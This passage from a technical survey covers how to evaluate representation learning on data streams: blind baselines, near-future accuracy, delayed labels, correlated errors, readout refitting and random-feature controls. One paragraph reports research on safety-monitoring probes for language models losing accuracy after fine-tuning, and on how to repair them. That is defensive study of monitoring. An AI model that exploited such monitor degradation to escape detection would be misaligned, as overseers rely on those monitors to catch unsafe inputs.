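$$\kappa_{per}=\frac{p-p_{per}}{1-p_{per}}$$

The best published result on the electricity stream, 89.6% on a subset of the data, comes to about 0.29. A simple classifier with a drift detector, which scored 81.2% in the 2020 benchmarking study, comes to about −0.28. The statistic fails in the opposite way when one class dominates. On the ozone stream, predicting every day that ozone will not be high gives about 0.4. An evaluator therefore needs both baselines, one that predicts the most common label and one that repeats the last label.

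Label runs can also make a faulty drift detector look useful. Many stream learners include a detector and, when it raises an alarm, replace the old model with a new one trained on recent data. Žliobaitė and colleagues show that false alarms can increase accuracy on a stream with label runs, because a model trained on only the last few examples behaves much like the rule that repeats the last label. Choosing a detector by online accuracy could therefore favor the one with the most false alarms.

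Whether any of this counts as cheating depends on what the team wants to know. If the true label always arrives before the next prediction is due, the last label is legitimate evidence and a good system should use it. Žliobaitė and colleagues do this by multiplying the classifier's probability for each class by $P(y_t\mid y_{t-1})/P(y_t)$, the factor by which the previous label makes that class more or less likely, and then rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose classes A and B are equally common and each label repeats 90% of the time. If the last label was A and the classifier gives A a probability of 0.3, the formula raises it to 0.79. The system then predicts A, although the classifier alone would have predicted B, and it will usually be right. Its accuracy is a fair measure of the whole system, but it doesn't show well how good the representation is.

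### High accuracy from an encoder that learns nothing

*Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) showed how far this can go with large neural networks. It used two streams of photographs in order of upload. CGLM has about 460,000 Wikimedia Commons pictures of 10,788 landmarks. CLOC has 39 million Flickr pictures, and the task is to predict which of about 700 regions each one was taken in.

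The paper's first test was a blind classifier, which predicts the most common of the last $K$ labels without seeing any images. On CGLM it worked best with $K=1$ and reached 50% online accuracy, against 0.01% for random guessing. On CLOC it reached 17% with $K=10$, against 2% for the paper's random baseline.

They then built a system to exploit the same weakness with a real network. OverAdapt takes an encoder that had already trained on a billion Instagram images and freezes it. Only the last linear layer learns from the stream, and it learns only from the newest images, with one update per incoming batch. Hammoud and colleagues compared it with variants that train the whole network or draw their training images at random from everything seen so far. They measured online accuracy during the run, and retention at the end on held-out images from the whole length of the stream. These are results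 on CGLM, in per cent:

| Training images | Part that learns | Online accuracy | Accuracy on past data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | Last layer only (OverAdapt) | 82 | 5 |
| Newest | Whole network | 78 | 7 |
| Random sample of all so far | Whole network | 34 | 42 |

OverAdapt beat the best existing method on this stream by more than 30 points of online accuracy. On CLOC, its accuracy was 27% online and 1% on past data.

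OverAdapt's encoder had the same weights at the end of the stream as at the beginning, so its 82% cannot be evidence that the system learned a representation from the stream. The last layer does use the pictures, since it did much better than the blind classifier. Its task is probably easy, because it only needs to tell the newest landmark from a few other recent ones.

Hammoud and colleagues take the low retention of the systems that train on the newest images as a sign of poor representations. That can't explain OverAdapt's 5%, because its encoder never changed. Its last layer lost the ability to classify older landmarks, and a new layer fitted to a balanced sample of past images might do much better with the same vectors. The first two rows of the table also don't isolate the effect of freezing, because the encoder in the second row was pre-trained on a smaller dataset, ImageNet. Both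 columns measure an encoder and a readout together, so neither shows how good the encoder is.

Carreira and colleagues report a similar result for video with the dummy model from the previous section, a blind baseline that predicts from the previous correct answers alone. For segmentation, it outputs the most frequent colours in the previous targets, where each colour stands for a type of object. These are the in-stream scores, where higher is better:

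| Model | One step ahead | Four steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Blind baseline | .547 | .307 |
| Trained on continuous video | .463 | .328 |
| Trained on shuffled video, 16 clips at a time | .495 | .382 |
| Trained on shuffled video, one clip at a time | .376 | .276 |

The blind baseline beat every trained model one step ahead, but four steps ahead, which is well under a second, it no longer beat two of the three. It did no better than chance on the held-out videos, because the answers there don't carry over from one clip to the next.

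Whether the blind baseline beat the trained model depended on the task. In depth prediction, the blind baseline had a lower in-stream error than the model trained on continuous video, both one step ahead (1.256 against 1.595) and, barely, four steps ahead (1.649 against 1.655). In pixel prediction on first-person video, one step ahead, the blind baseline's error was about twice the trained model's (.038 against .018). Evaluators should therefore run a blind baseline for every task and prediction distance, since it takes almost no compute.

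### Near-future accuracy

Blind rules lose their advantage when the test moves further ahead, and Hammoud and colleagues turn this into a measure. Instead of testing the model on the next example, they skip $S$ examples:

$$a_t^{(S)}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } f_t(x_{t+1+S})=y_{t+1+S}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The average of these results is near-future accuracy, and $S=0$ gives ordinary online accuracy. To choose $S$, they use the blind classifier as a measuring instrument:

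1. For each candidate $S$, find the number of past labels $K$ with which the blind classifier does best.
2. Record its accuracy at that $S$.
3. Take the smallest $S$ at which it does no better than random guessing.

In the toy stream, the blind rule is right when the latest training label and the test label come from the same run, which happens with probability $1-(S+1)/10$. Its accuracy is about 90% at $S=0$ and about 50% at $S=4$, and it is at chance level from $S=9$ onward. The same procedure gave $S=256$ for CGLM and $S=16{,}384$ for CLOC.

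At these distances the ranking reversed. The systems trained on the newest images lost about 70% of their accuracy on CGLM, while those trained on random past images scored about the same as before and were now well ahead. A system trained on batches of half newest and half past images had online accuracy between the two. Its near-future accuracy almost matched that of the system trained only on past images, though it retained less.

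Hammoud and colleagues conclude that retention and adaptation are closely linked, and that models do well on new data because they retain and reuse old data. Their results fit this conclusion, but the streams may explain part of the link. When landmarks recur and the pictures change slowly, data from the near future closely resemble data from the whole past, so a model that retains what it learned from past data will do well on both. On a stream where new data contradict old data, the two scores could diverge again.

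The larger $S$ is, the more the data can drift between training and test. A low near-future score may mean that the model learned badly, or that the stream has changed since the model's last update, so Hammoud and colleagues choose the smallest $S$ that works. Even the smallest $S$ misses some adaptation. If a change on CLOC lasts for 10,000 images, every model that trained on some of it is tested at least 16,384 images later, when the change is over, so the score doesn't reflect how well the model adapted to it.

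Testing $S$ examples ahead is also harder on a live stream than on a stored one, where the evaluator can look ahead in the file. On a live stream, the evaluator has to either keep a copy of each model until its test example arrives or hold back the latest $S$ examples from training. With batches of 128 images, as in the CLOC experiments, $S=16{,}384$ means keeping 128 copies at a time. Holding back the data takes less storage, but the tested model has then always trained on $S$ fewer examples than it could have.

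The blind classifier can miss some kinds of dependence. If two labels strictly alternate, repeating the last one scores 0%, although a rule that always switches would score 100%. The check also uses only labels, and two pictures taken by the same photographer on the same afternoon can have similar light and framing even when their labels differ. In forecasting, where inputs and labels are often the same series, researchers have long left a gap between training and test data for this reason. *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (2019) describes a blockwise version of prequential evaluation that leaves an unused block between the training and test blocks. An evaluator who suspects that the inputs are correlated can try several gap lengths and see where the trained models' scores level off.

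### When labels arrive late

The procedure above assumes that each label arrives before the next example. But a bank may not learn that a payment was fraudulent until weeks later. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) distinguishes immediate labels, delayed labels, and labels that never arrive, in which case prequential evaluation is impossible.

When labels are delayed, the evaluator should save the model's prediction when the input arrives, put the example in a queue, and score the saved prediction when the label arrives, before the model trains on the example. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) follows this procedure. The evaluator should not replace the saved prediction with a new one made when the label arrives, because the model may have trained on labels from neighbouring examples in the meantime. Comparing predictions from different moments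 can still be useful. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) describes continuous re-evaluation, which scores the first prediction for an example, any later ones, and the last one before the label arrives. The first score measures the prediction the user received, and the difference between the first and last scores measures how much the model improved on that example before its label arrived.

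A delay also weakens the blind rules. If every label takes $d$ examples to arrive, the latest label that a blind rule can repeat is $d$ examples old, so the delay works like the shift $S$. On the toy stream, a delay of ten examples lowers the blind rule's accuracy from 90% to chance. Benchmarks that supply labels immediately therefore tend to overstate how well systems will perform when they have to wait for labels in use.

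After a drift, the model cannot learn the new relation between inputs and labels from examples until labels from the new conditions arrive. *DT-GOL* (2026) calls this wait the blind adaptation zone and scores it separately, by average accuracy and by the largest drop from the accuracy before the drift. In its test on artificial data, the two best methods had the same average accuracy, .639, but one dropped by .127 at worst and the other by .213. A single average over the whole stream would hide this difference.

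Late labels distort windowed scores even when the evaluation is otherwise correct. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 70% on the first of the month and every label takes seven days to arrive. A seven-day score that counts examples by the date of their label stays at 90% until the eighth and doesn't reach 70% until the fifteenth. If the delays vary, each window mixes predictions from different weeks. Shankar and colleagues simulated varying delays in their taxi data by giving each ride's label a random delay and keeping only 10% of the labels, and the seven-day curve visibly differed from the true one.

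If labels arrive late for reasons unrelated to the example or the prediction, the score is late but not biased. The score is biased if the model's decisions or the labels affect which labels arrive. A lender, for example, learns whether applicants repay only if it accepts them. If a model is correct for 90% of 600 accepted applicants and 60% of 400 rejected ones, its accuracy is 78%, but the lender will measure 90%, and collecting more data in the same way will not correct the error.

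Two methods can estimate performance until labels arrive. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework* counts each unlabelled example according to the model's probabilities. If the model predicts fraud with a probability of 0.8, the example counts as 0.8 of a correct prediction and 0.2 of a false alarm. This depends on the model's probabilities matching real frequencies, which is hardest to guarantee right after a drift. In tests on real data, the method recovered recall in some settings but only partly corrected precision and $F_1$. Shankar and colleagues divide the inputs into groups, such as pick-up areas, and weight the model's training accuracy in each group by the group's share of current data. This allows for a changing mix of inputs but assumes that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. If the accuracy measured on real labels later differs from the estimate, that is a sign that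 the relation has changed. In their data, the measured and estimated accuracy began to differ around the start of the pandemic.

### How many independent scores there are

Prequential evaluation produces one result per example, so there are many results and the error bars look small. The usual standard error of an accuracy $p$ over $n$ examples, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, assumes that the results are independent, which they seldom are on a stream. Žliobaitė and colleagues show that when the data are correlated over time, a classifier's errors generally are too, except in special cases such as equal error rates for both classes. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series* (2018) adds that even a sudden drift can produce a long stretch of correlated errors.

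Suppose the correlation between two results that are $k$ examples apart is $\rho^k$, so that it is $\rho$ for neighbours and fades with distance. The variance of the mean is then, for large $n$:

$$\text{Var}(A)\approx\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\Big(1+2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\rho^k\Big)=\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$$

This is the variance that $n(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$ independent results would have. For 10,000 results and $\rho=0.9$, that is $10{,}000\times0.1/1.9\approx526$ independent results. For a model with 70% accuracy, the standard error is then about 2.0 points, compared with 0.46 from the usual formula. Such a model makes mistakes in stretches of about 14 and is then right for about 33 examples in a row, so 10,000 results contain about 210 of these cycles.

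The effect on short windows is more serious. With the same correlation, a window of 1,000 results is equivalent to about 53 independent ones, and its standard error is more than 6 points. The curve can move by 10 points or more while the model and the data stay the same, and someone looking only at the curve might report a drift that never happened.

Real correlations may not fade in this regular way. An evaluator can avoid the assumption by splitting the results into blocks much longer than the typical stretch of errors, then dividing the standard deviation of the block accuracies by the square root of the number of blocks. If 10,000 results make 20 blocks of 500 and the block accuracies have a standard deviation of 9 points, the standard error is again about 2 points. This works while the stream is fairly stable. If accuracy changes during the run, the spread between blocks includes that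 drift as well as noise.

Comparing two models is harder still. A popular choice is McNemar's test, which takes the examples where exactly one of the two models is right and checks whether one model is right on more of them than chance would explain. In *Efficient Online Evaluation of Big Data Stream Classifiers*, Bifet, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2015) applied it to pairs of random forests (collections of decision trees) that differed only in their random seed. A test at the 5% level should find a difference in about 5% of such pairs. McNemar's test found one in 42% to 80%, depending on how they divided the data. Two forests with different seeds end up slightly different, and with enough examples the test will detect a tiny gap that doesn't show which method is better.

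Bifet and colleagues recommend training several copies of each model in parallel, for example ten. For each new example, they pick one copy at random to test on it and train the other nine on it. This gives ten pairs of scores for comparing two methods. Two simple tests on these pairs found false differences in 10% to 12% of cases, which is still too many but far fewer than McNemar's test found. They also detected a real difference, created by randomising 5% of one model's predictions, in 83% to 84% of cases.

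Keeping ten copies is practical for a decision tree, but for a large encoder it takes nine times the training, and most teams will have only one run of each model. They can still test both models on the same examples, subtract one model's result from the other's on each, and apply the block method to the differences. This cancels out the effect of examples that are hard for both models. The resulting standard error applies only to these two trained models on this stretch of the stream, so a second run with a different seed could still reverse a small gap.

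## Measuring the representation apart from the classifier

When online accuracy or a score in the accuracy matrix falls, the encoder may have lost information, or its vectors may have moved so that the readout no longer fits them.

Suppose a news encoder gives relevant articles vectors near (1, 0) and irrelevant ones vectors near (0, 1), and the readout labels an article relevant when the first number is larger. If further training swaps the two numbers, the readout gets every article wrong, although the two groups are as far apart as before and a new readout would get every article right. If further training instead moves both groups to (0.5, 0.5), no readout can separate them, yet the old one still gets about 50% right by chance, a higher score than after the harmless swap.

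The same holds for any affine change (a matrix multiplication plus a shift) whose matrix has an inverse. If the new vectors are $g'(x)=Ag(x)+c$, then

$$Wg(x)+b=WA^{-1}g'(x)+\big(b-WA^{-1}c\big)$$

so a linear readout with weights $WA^{-1}$ gives exactly the old scores on the new vectors.

A readout can also go out of date while the encoder stays the same, as the classifiers on CLEAR did when the photographs changed. To rule this out, the evaluator should use the same test inputs for both checkpoints.

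### Scoring the old readout and then fitting a new one

The test that separates the two causes takes three scores:

1. At the earlier checkpoint, fit a readout on labelled examples and score it on held-out ones. Call the result $S_{\text{then}}$.
2. At the later checkpoint, pass the same held-out inputs through the new encoder and score the old readout on the new vectors. This gives $S_{\text{old}}$.
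3. Pass the same labelled training examples through the new encoder, fit a new readout from scratch with the same settings, and score it on the held-out inputs. This gives $S_{\text{new}}$.

The total drop then splits into two parts:

$$S_{\text{then}}-S_{\text{old}}=\underbrace{(S_{\text{then}}-S_{\text{new}})}_{\text{lost by the encoder}}+\underbrace{(S_{\text{new}}-S_{\text{old}})}_{\text{readout no longer fits}}$$

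Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, make a similar distinction for networks that learn a sequence of tasks. They call the drop in the network's own output accuracy shallow forgetting and the drop in the accuracy of a freshly fitted linear probe deep forgetting. Refitting takes fairly little compute if the evaluator passes all the training inputs through the frozen encoder once, stores the vectors, and trains a new linear layer on them, as in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026). The stored vectors are valid only for the checkpoint that produced them.

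*Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) reports an extreme case. A network's score on its first task fell from .548 to .000 after later training. A new linear layer trained on the frozen encoder scored .415. By the formula above, .133 of the drop comes from the encoder and .415 from the old output layer.

In the same experiment, the researchers fitted separate linear readouts to successive blocks of the network, and accuracy fell from .669 at the first block to .468 at the fourth. The first block's readout did better than the whole network had when it first learned the task, so its score can't come only from retained memory. A new readout learns the task again from labels, and it can succeed using simple visual features that would have been there in any case. The refitted score therefore measures how much usable information the vectors contain, and the evaluator needs a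 control to find out how much of it came from training on the stream.

### Readouts that failed while the information survived

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on language models of about 2 and 7 billion parameters to flag safety-relevant inputs, such as prompts containing personal information. Duan then froze the probes, updated the models in twelve ways, and tested the probes on the updated models using AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

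After fine-tuning, probe AUC fell by at least .05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the fine-tuning method. After quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, it fell that much in only 1% to 3%. Across all updates, AUC fell by at least .05 in 57% of cases when the probe detected personal information, but in 8% when it distinguished harmless prompts from similar-looking unsafe ones. In a sample of 42 cases, new probes fitted to the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so nearly all the information was still in the models.

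Duan also repaired the old probes without labels. The method runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fits a linear map from the new vectors to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped vectors. It repaired all 111 degraded cases by a lenient criterion, which counted a case as repaired if it regained half the lost AUC or rose above .70. But the probes for personal information, which had lost .13 to .15, returned to between .853 and .861, against .855 before the update. Maps fitted to wrongly paired prompts made the probes much worse, so the repair depended on pairing each prompt's new vector with its old one.

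Those models each went through a single update, whereas Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, studied small language models that continued to train. Probe performance fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps, and an affine map fitted without labels restored it in all nine cases tested. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss, so an evaluator who allows only rotations could mistake the rest for lost information.

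Dingeto also reports a case in which the information did disappear. One training objective pulled the model's internal vectors towards what a second model could reconstruct from a written description of them. Newly fitted probes lost accuracy too, while the model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, stayed the same. Refitting a probe distinguished this case from the earlier one, which the old probe and the training loss could not have done.

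In *Lost or Hidden?*, a study of image learning, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear map from the vectors a network produced later in training back to its earlier ones. They then counted how many of the internal features active on an old task became active again. The map recovered many features that had seemed lost, and a simple nonlinear map did no better. Over a sequence of ten tasks, recovery weakened somewhat as tasks accumulated under three of the four training methods.

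Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, give a reason to expect less recovery on a long stream. They trained a model on English and French, then continued on English alone. The model nearly stopped writing French well before step 100, but its representation of French sentences began to degrade only after that. In experiments with an artificial grammar, the time until the outputs changed was proportional to $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the time until the representation eroded was proportional to $1/\eta^2$. They attribute the slow erosion to random noise accumulating in the weights. If the same applies to a stream, a test after a few updates will mostly find readouts that no longer fit, and losses in the representation itself may appear only after many more.

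Realignment is useful where labels are expensive, but it needs a saved copy of the old encoder and a set of inputs to run through both versions. It also measures only retention, because it maps the new vectors back to the old space and ignores anything the encoder has since learned that doesn't fit there. To measure improvement, the evaluator has to fit a new readout.

### What each readout measures

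The score after refitting still depends on the type of readout. Some readouts can only use information that the encoder has made easy to extract, while others do much of the learning themselves.

| Readout | What the evaluator fits | What a high score reflects | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Nothing; the closest labelled vectors vote on the class | Examples of a class lie close together | Information in directions with little variance hardly counts |
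| Linear | One weighted sum of the vector's numbers per class | Straight boundaries separate the classes | Long vectors make this easier, even without training |
| Attentive | A layer that weights the image's patches, then a linear classifier | Useful information is somewhere in the patch vectors | The readout has more parameters and learns more itself |
| Full fine-tuning | The readout and all of the encoder's weights | The encoder is a good starting point for further training | The labelled data may do most of the work |
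| Trained alongside the encoder | A linear layer that updates during the stream | The encoder is good and the readout keeps up with it | The readout may lag, or exploit runs of equal labels |

A nearest-neighbour readout has no weights, but its stored vectors can become outdated when the encoder changes. If a publisher compares today's article with vectors from last month's encoder, the distances are between vectors from two different spaces. The evaluator therefore has to re-encode the labelled examples with the current encoder at every checkpoint.

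Training a readout alongside the encoder gives a continuous score with almost no extra computation. Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026), in *IDEST*, call this online probing, and they block the readout's gradients from reaching the encoder, which keeps the labels from helping to train it. Online probing is well suited to monitoring, and if the score drops, fitting a new readout to a frozen checkpoint can show whether the encoder caused the drop.

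### The same encoders under two readouts

Martinović, Knobel and Asano (2026), in *I Have a Stream*, provide a clear example of the choice of readout changing the result. They trained masked autoencoders, which learn by hiding most of an image's patches and reconstructing them, on a 12-hour video of a walk through London. One version saw the frames in order, in batches of neighbouring frames, and the other saw the same frames shuffled. They then tested the encoders on ImageNet classification in two ways. In full fine-tuning, all the weights continued to learn from ImageNet's labels. In attentive probing, the encoder stayed frozen. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a small vision transformer (ViT-S) and a larger one (ViT-B):

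| Encoder | ViT-S, fine-tuning | ViT-S, attentive probing | ViT-B, fine-tuning | ViT-B, attentive probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 71.9 | not reported | 78.5 | not reported |
| Masked autoencoder, streaming | 77.1 | 33.4 | 80.0 | 37.3 |
| Masked autoencoder, offline | 77.0 | 40.0 | 81.2 | 46.4 |

With ViT-S, the order of the frames made no apparent difference under fine-tuning, but the streaming encoder was 6.6 points behind under attentive probing. Fine-tuning on ImageNet's more than one million labelled training images takes even an untrained network to 71.9%, and training on the video first adds only about five points, in either order. Attentive probing keeps the encoder frozen, so the encoder can't make up for its weaknesses by learning from the labels, and the difference between the two encoders shows.

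The untrained row also changes how the ViT-B results look. A gap of 1.2 points under fine-tuning seems small. But streaming training improved on the untrained network by 1.5 points and offline training by 2.7, so the streaming encoder gained only a little over half as much. This share is often more informative than the raw gap:

$$\text{share of the offline gain}=\frac{S_{\text{stream}}-S_{\text{untrained}}}{S_{\text{offline}}-S_{\text{untrained}}}$$

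Under fine-tuning, it is about 1 for ViT-S and about 0.56 for ViT-B. It can't be computed for attentive probing because there is no untrained score, so some of the 33.4% may come from the architecture and the readout.

Fine-tuning can reveal a difference when the downstream task has few labels. On Cityscapes, where the model labels every pixel of a street scene, the fine-tuned streaming ViT-S scored 61.3 and the offline one 63.5, compared with 47.7 for the untrained network. The starting point mattered more there, probably in part because Cityscapes has only about 3,000 finely labelled training images.

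A team that will fine-tune its encoder on a large labelled set can reasonably go by the fine-tuning scores. If several applications will share one frozen encoder, the probing scores are the relevant ones. For the question of what the encoder learned from the stream, probing the frozen encoder is the better test. (The method that Martinović and colleagues propose, StreamMAE, closes the probing gap, with 40.2% for ViT-S.)

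### An untrained encoder as the control

Every probing result should be reported with the score of an untrained encoder that has the same architecture and vector length, with the same readout fitted to the same labels. Without this baseline, a harmful training method can appear to help. Martinović and colleagues also trained a ViT-S on the video stream with MoCo v3, a method that learns by telling images apart. After fine-tuning, it reached 68.7% on ImageNet, compared with 71.9% for a network fine-tuned from random weights, so training on the stream had made the encoder a worse starting point.

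The right control for an encoder that was pre-trained before the stream began is a frozen copy of the pre-trained encoder. OverAdapt, for example, would show no improvement over this control.

A control can also be a fixed random function that is not a neural network. Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024) built one called RanDumb in *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations*. It multiplies an image's pixels by random numbers chosen before any data arrive, then takes the sine and cosine of the results to produce a vector of about 25,000 numbers. The classifier keeps the mean vector of each class and a covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together. It assigns a new image to the class with the nearest mean, after rescaling the space so that strongly varying or correlated directions don't dominate the distance, a step called decorrelation. RanDumb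 processes each image once, along with its mirror image, and stores none.

The researchers compared it with published methods on small photographs, with classes arriving one at a time. These are accuracies on all classes at the end, in per cent, for CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes):

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| VAE-GC, networks trained on the stream | 42.7 | 19.7 |
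| PEC, networks trained on the stream | 58.9 | 26.5 |
| RanDumb | 55.6 | 28.6 |
| RanDumb's classifier on raw pixels | 41.6 | 19.0 |
| Network trained once through shuffled data | 74.2 | 33.0 |

Prabhu and colleagues conclude that networks trained on these streams learn poor representations. RanDumb, which uses random features, can beat the trained system VAE-GC by 13 points, but the two differ in classifier as well as representation. VAE-GC trains a generative network for each class and picks the class under which the image is most probable, while RanDumb uses class means and decorrelation.

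The ablations suggest that a good part of RanDumb's advantage over VAE-GC could come from its classifier. On CIFAR-100, removing the decorrelation step but keeping the random features lowered RanDumb's accuracy from 28.6% to 12.0%. That 16.6-point drop is almost twice its 8.9-point lead over VAE-GC. On CIFAR-10, RanDumb's classifier came within about a point of VAE-GC when applied directly to raw pixels. The direct test would be to fit the same decorrelating classifier to the random features and to vectors from a network trained on the stream, and compare the results.

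PEC was the only method in this comparison that beat RanDumb on CIFAR-10, and it also relies on a random function. For each class, it trains a small network to imitate a fixed random network on that class's images, then assigns a new image to the class whose network imitates best. Methods that are allowed to store old images can also beat RanDumb. With 1,000 stored images and two classes arriving at a time, a method that trains a network from scratch on the stored images reached 61.2% on CIFAR-10.

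The control can also show that a benchmark is too easy to measure representation learning. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the random features in RanDumb scored 98.3%, the same as a network trained offline on the shuffled data.

### Why random features can pass a linear test

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) starts from a classical result that gives a reason to expect good scores from untrained encoders. If a random feature map is rich enough and its vectors have enough dimensions, a linear readout can recover almost any sufficiently smooth quantity from them to any desired accuracy. High probe accuracy may therefore mean only that the encoder produces many varied features.

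In one simulation, a fixed random function turned two hidden numbers into 256 inputs, and a linear readout had to recover the two numbers from the vectors a small neural network produced. With untrained networks, the readout's $R^2$, the share of variance it explains, rose with the number of dimensions in the vectors and reached about 1 at around 100. Beyond that, the test no longer distinguished trained networks from untrained ones. RanDumb's accuracy also rises with the number of dimensions, gaining 10.4 points on CIFAR-10 between 1,000 and 25,000. Comparing encoders with different numbers of dimensions by linear probe alone is therefore risky.

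Kutluozen and colleagues suggest three further measurements:

- Reverse prediction predicts the vector from the hidden factors and asks how much of the vector's variance they explain. With vectors of 1,024 numbers, the share was .99 for a network trained with strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights), .78 for one trained without it, and about .2 for an untrained network. The linear readout scored 1.00 on both trained networks.
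- Spectral concentration asks whether the directions in which the vectors vary most are linear functions of the factors.
- Out-of-distribution testing fits a readout under one condition, such as one drawing style, and scores it under another.

Out-of-distribution testing is the easiest to apply to a stream, because the evaluator can fit the readout on one period and test it on a later one. The other two need inputs whose underlying factors are known, which rules out most real streams. A low score on them also doesn't prove that the encoder is bad, because a general news encoder, for example, should vary with many things besides the topic the evaluator tests for.

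The simulation had only two smooth factors, and real classification is harder. On CIFAR-10, random features stayed 18.6 points below a network trained once on shuffled data. The theorem shows what is possible with very long vectors, so an evaluator still has to run the control to see how well random features do on a particular task.

### Which data the readout may learn from

A new readout needs labelled examples, and on a stream the evaluator must decide how late those examples may be. Suppose someone saves a news encoder at the end of June and tests it on July's articles, with these invented results:

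| Readout | Accuracy on July's articles |
|---|---|
| Fitted at the end of May, to May's encoder | 70% |
| Refitted to June's encoder, on articles up to the end of June | 78% |
| Refitted to June's encoder, on a shuffled sample of the whole year | 88% |

Refitting gains 8 points, the difference between the first two rows. A team could have reached 78% in June if the labels had arrived by then, but not 88%, because that readout was trained on articles that had not yet been written. Those articles may include topics that first appeared in the summer, and their labels may reflect changes in which articles readers considered relevant. As with any shuffled sample of news, they may also cover the same events as the test articles.

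The whole-year readout is still useful for estimating how well the June encoder's vectors can separate July's articles when the readout has been trained on other articles from July. If its score is high and the past-only readout's score is low, the encoder has kept the necessary information and the relation between vectors and labels has changed. If both scores are low, the problem is more likely in the encoder. The evaluator should report this result as a diagnostic, separately from any claim about performance in use. The readout must not train on the test articles, and it is safer to exclude articles from the surrounding days as well.

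Even when an evaluator fits the readout only to past data, the choice of examples affects the result. If the evaluator uses all labelled examples so far, the December readout has twelve times as many as the January one, so its accuracy may rise even if the encoder hasn't improved. Using the same number of examples at each checkpoint avoids this. The examples should be recent if labels have changed meaning, but should cover the whole past evenly if the claim is about retention. A readout fitted only to recent classes will fail on old ones regardless of what the encoder has kept.

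A good encoder can look bad when its readout is trained on too few examples. Lanzillotta and colleagues trained networks with replay from stores of old data of different sizes. Even a small store kept the old classes linearly separable, but the network's own output layer needed a far larger store to classify them well, and the gap closed only when the network kept nearly all the old data. They attribute this to the stored examples of each class collapsing into a tight cluster during training. Many boundaries separate these clusters perfectly, but most of them are in the wrong place for the full classes. An evaluator who fits a new readout to the model's own store of old examples risks repeating this failure and blaming the encoder. The readout should therefore be trained on a separate labelled set that the encoder didn't train on.

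A fixed labelled set from outside the stream, such as ImageNet, avoids the problem of future data and gives the same test at every checkpoint. But it can miss important drift, as the CLIP comparison showed.

### Measures that need no labels

Refitting readouts at many checkpoints takes labels and computing time. A few measures use only the geometry of the vectors. Mordacq and colleagues' IDEST estimates intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the vectors vary locally. A sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2 even when it is crumpled up in a three-dimensional room. IDEST computes it as follows:

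1. Take random subsets of the vectors, of increasing size $n$.
2. For each subset, find the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of lines that connects all the points, and measure its total length $L(n)$.
3. Since $L(n)$ grows roughly in proportion to $n^{(d-1)/d}$ for data of dimension $d$, plot $\log L(n)$ against $\log n$ and fit a line with slope $m$. The estimate is $d=1/(1-m)$.

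A slope of 0.90 gives a dimension of 10, and a slope of 0.95 gives 20. Among 33 pre-trained image models, those with a lower dimension tended to have higher linear-probe accuracy, with a rank correlation of about −0.8 on each of four datasets. The dimension also fell as accuracy rose during the training of three self-supervised methods. For a small vision transformer on ImageNet, IDEST took 1.8 minutes and a linear probe took 65.8 minutes. At that rate, evaluating 50 checkpoints would take 1.5 hours with IDEST and about 55 hours with linear probes.

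The results for choosing between models are more mixed. Mordacq and colleagues trained each of the three methods with many settings, then used several measures to pick the best version of each without labels. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy, in per cent, of each version picked. RankMe, an older measure, gives higher scores to vectors that spread over many directions.

| Training method | Best version | Picked by IDEST | Picked by RankMe |
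|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 69.1 | 65.5 | 69.1 |
| DINO | 69.1 | 65.5 | 63.6 |
| I-JEPA | 66.5 | 66.4 | 61.9 |

Selecting a version with IDEST never led to a very bad choice, but twice the selected version was 3.6 points below the best one. IDEST was also less informative during the first ten epochs of training, and models trained on both images and text fitted the pattern less well.

All of these tests used offline training, and a stream adds problems they didn't cover. The measured dimension depends on the inputs as well as the encoder, so an hour of video in a dark room would give a low dimension even if the encoder had learned nothing. The evaluator should therefore use the same reference inputs at every checkpoint. A low dimension can also be a sign of failure, since an encoder that puts every input on a single line has a dimension of 1 and is nearly useless. Until someone tests these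 measures on encoders that learn from drifting data, it is sensible to run them often and fit a new readout whenever the dimension changes sharply. Even when the dimension is stable, the evaluator should occasionally refit the readout, because the vectors may no longer separate the classes.

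## Scoring how quickly a classifier learns from the representation

Refitting a readout gives one score for one amount of labelled data, but two encoders can reach the same score with very different numbers of labels. This matters on a stream because labels from new conditions arrive slowly after a drift, so an encoder whose readout needs 100 labels is more useful than one whose readout needs 10,000. Prequential description length measures how quickly the readout learns. Like online accuracy, it tests the readout on each example before training on it, but it adds up the losses instead of counting correct answers.

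### Labels as a message

For each example, the readout gives every class a probability. The evaluator looks up the probability of the correct label, records minus its logarithm, and only then trains the readout on the example. With $\theta_{t-1}$ for the readout's weights after $t-1$ examples, the total is

$$L=\sum_{t=1}^{N}-\log_2 p\big(y_t\mid g(x_t),\theta_{t-1}\big)$$

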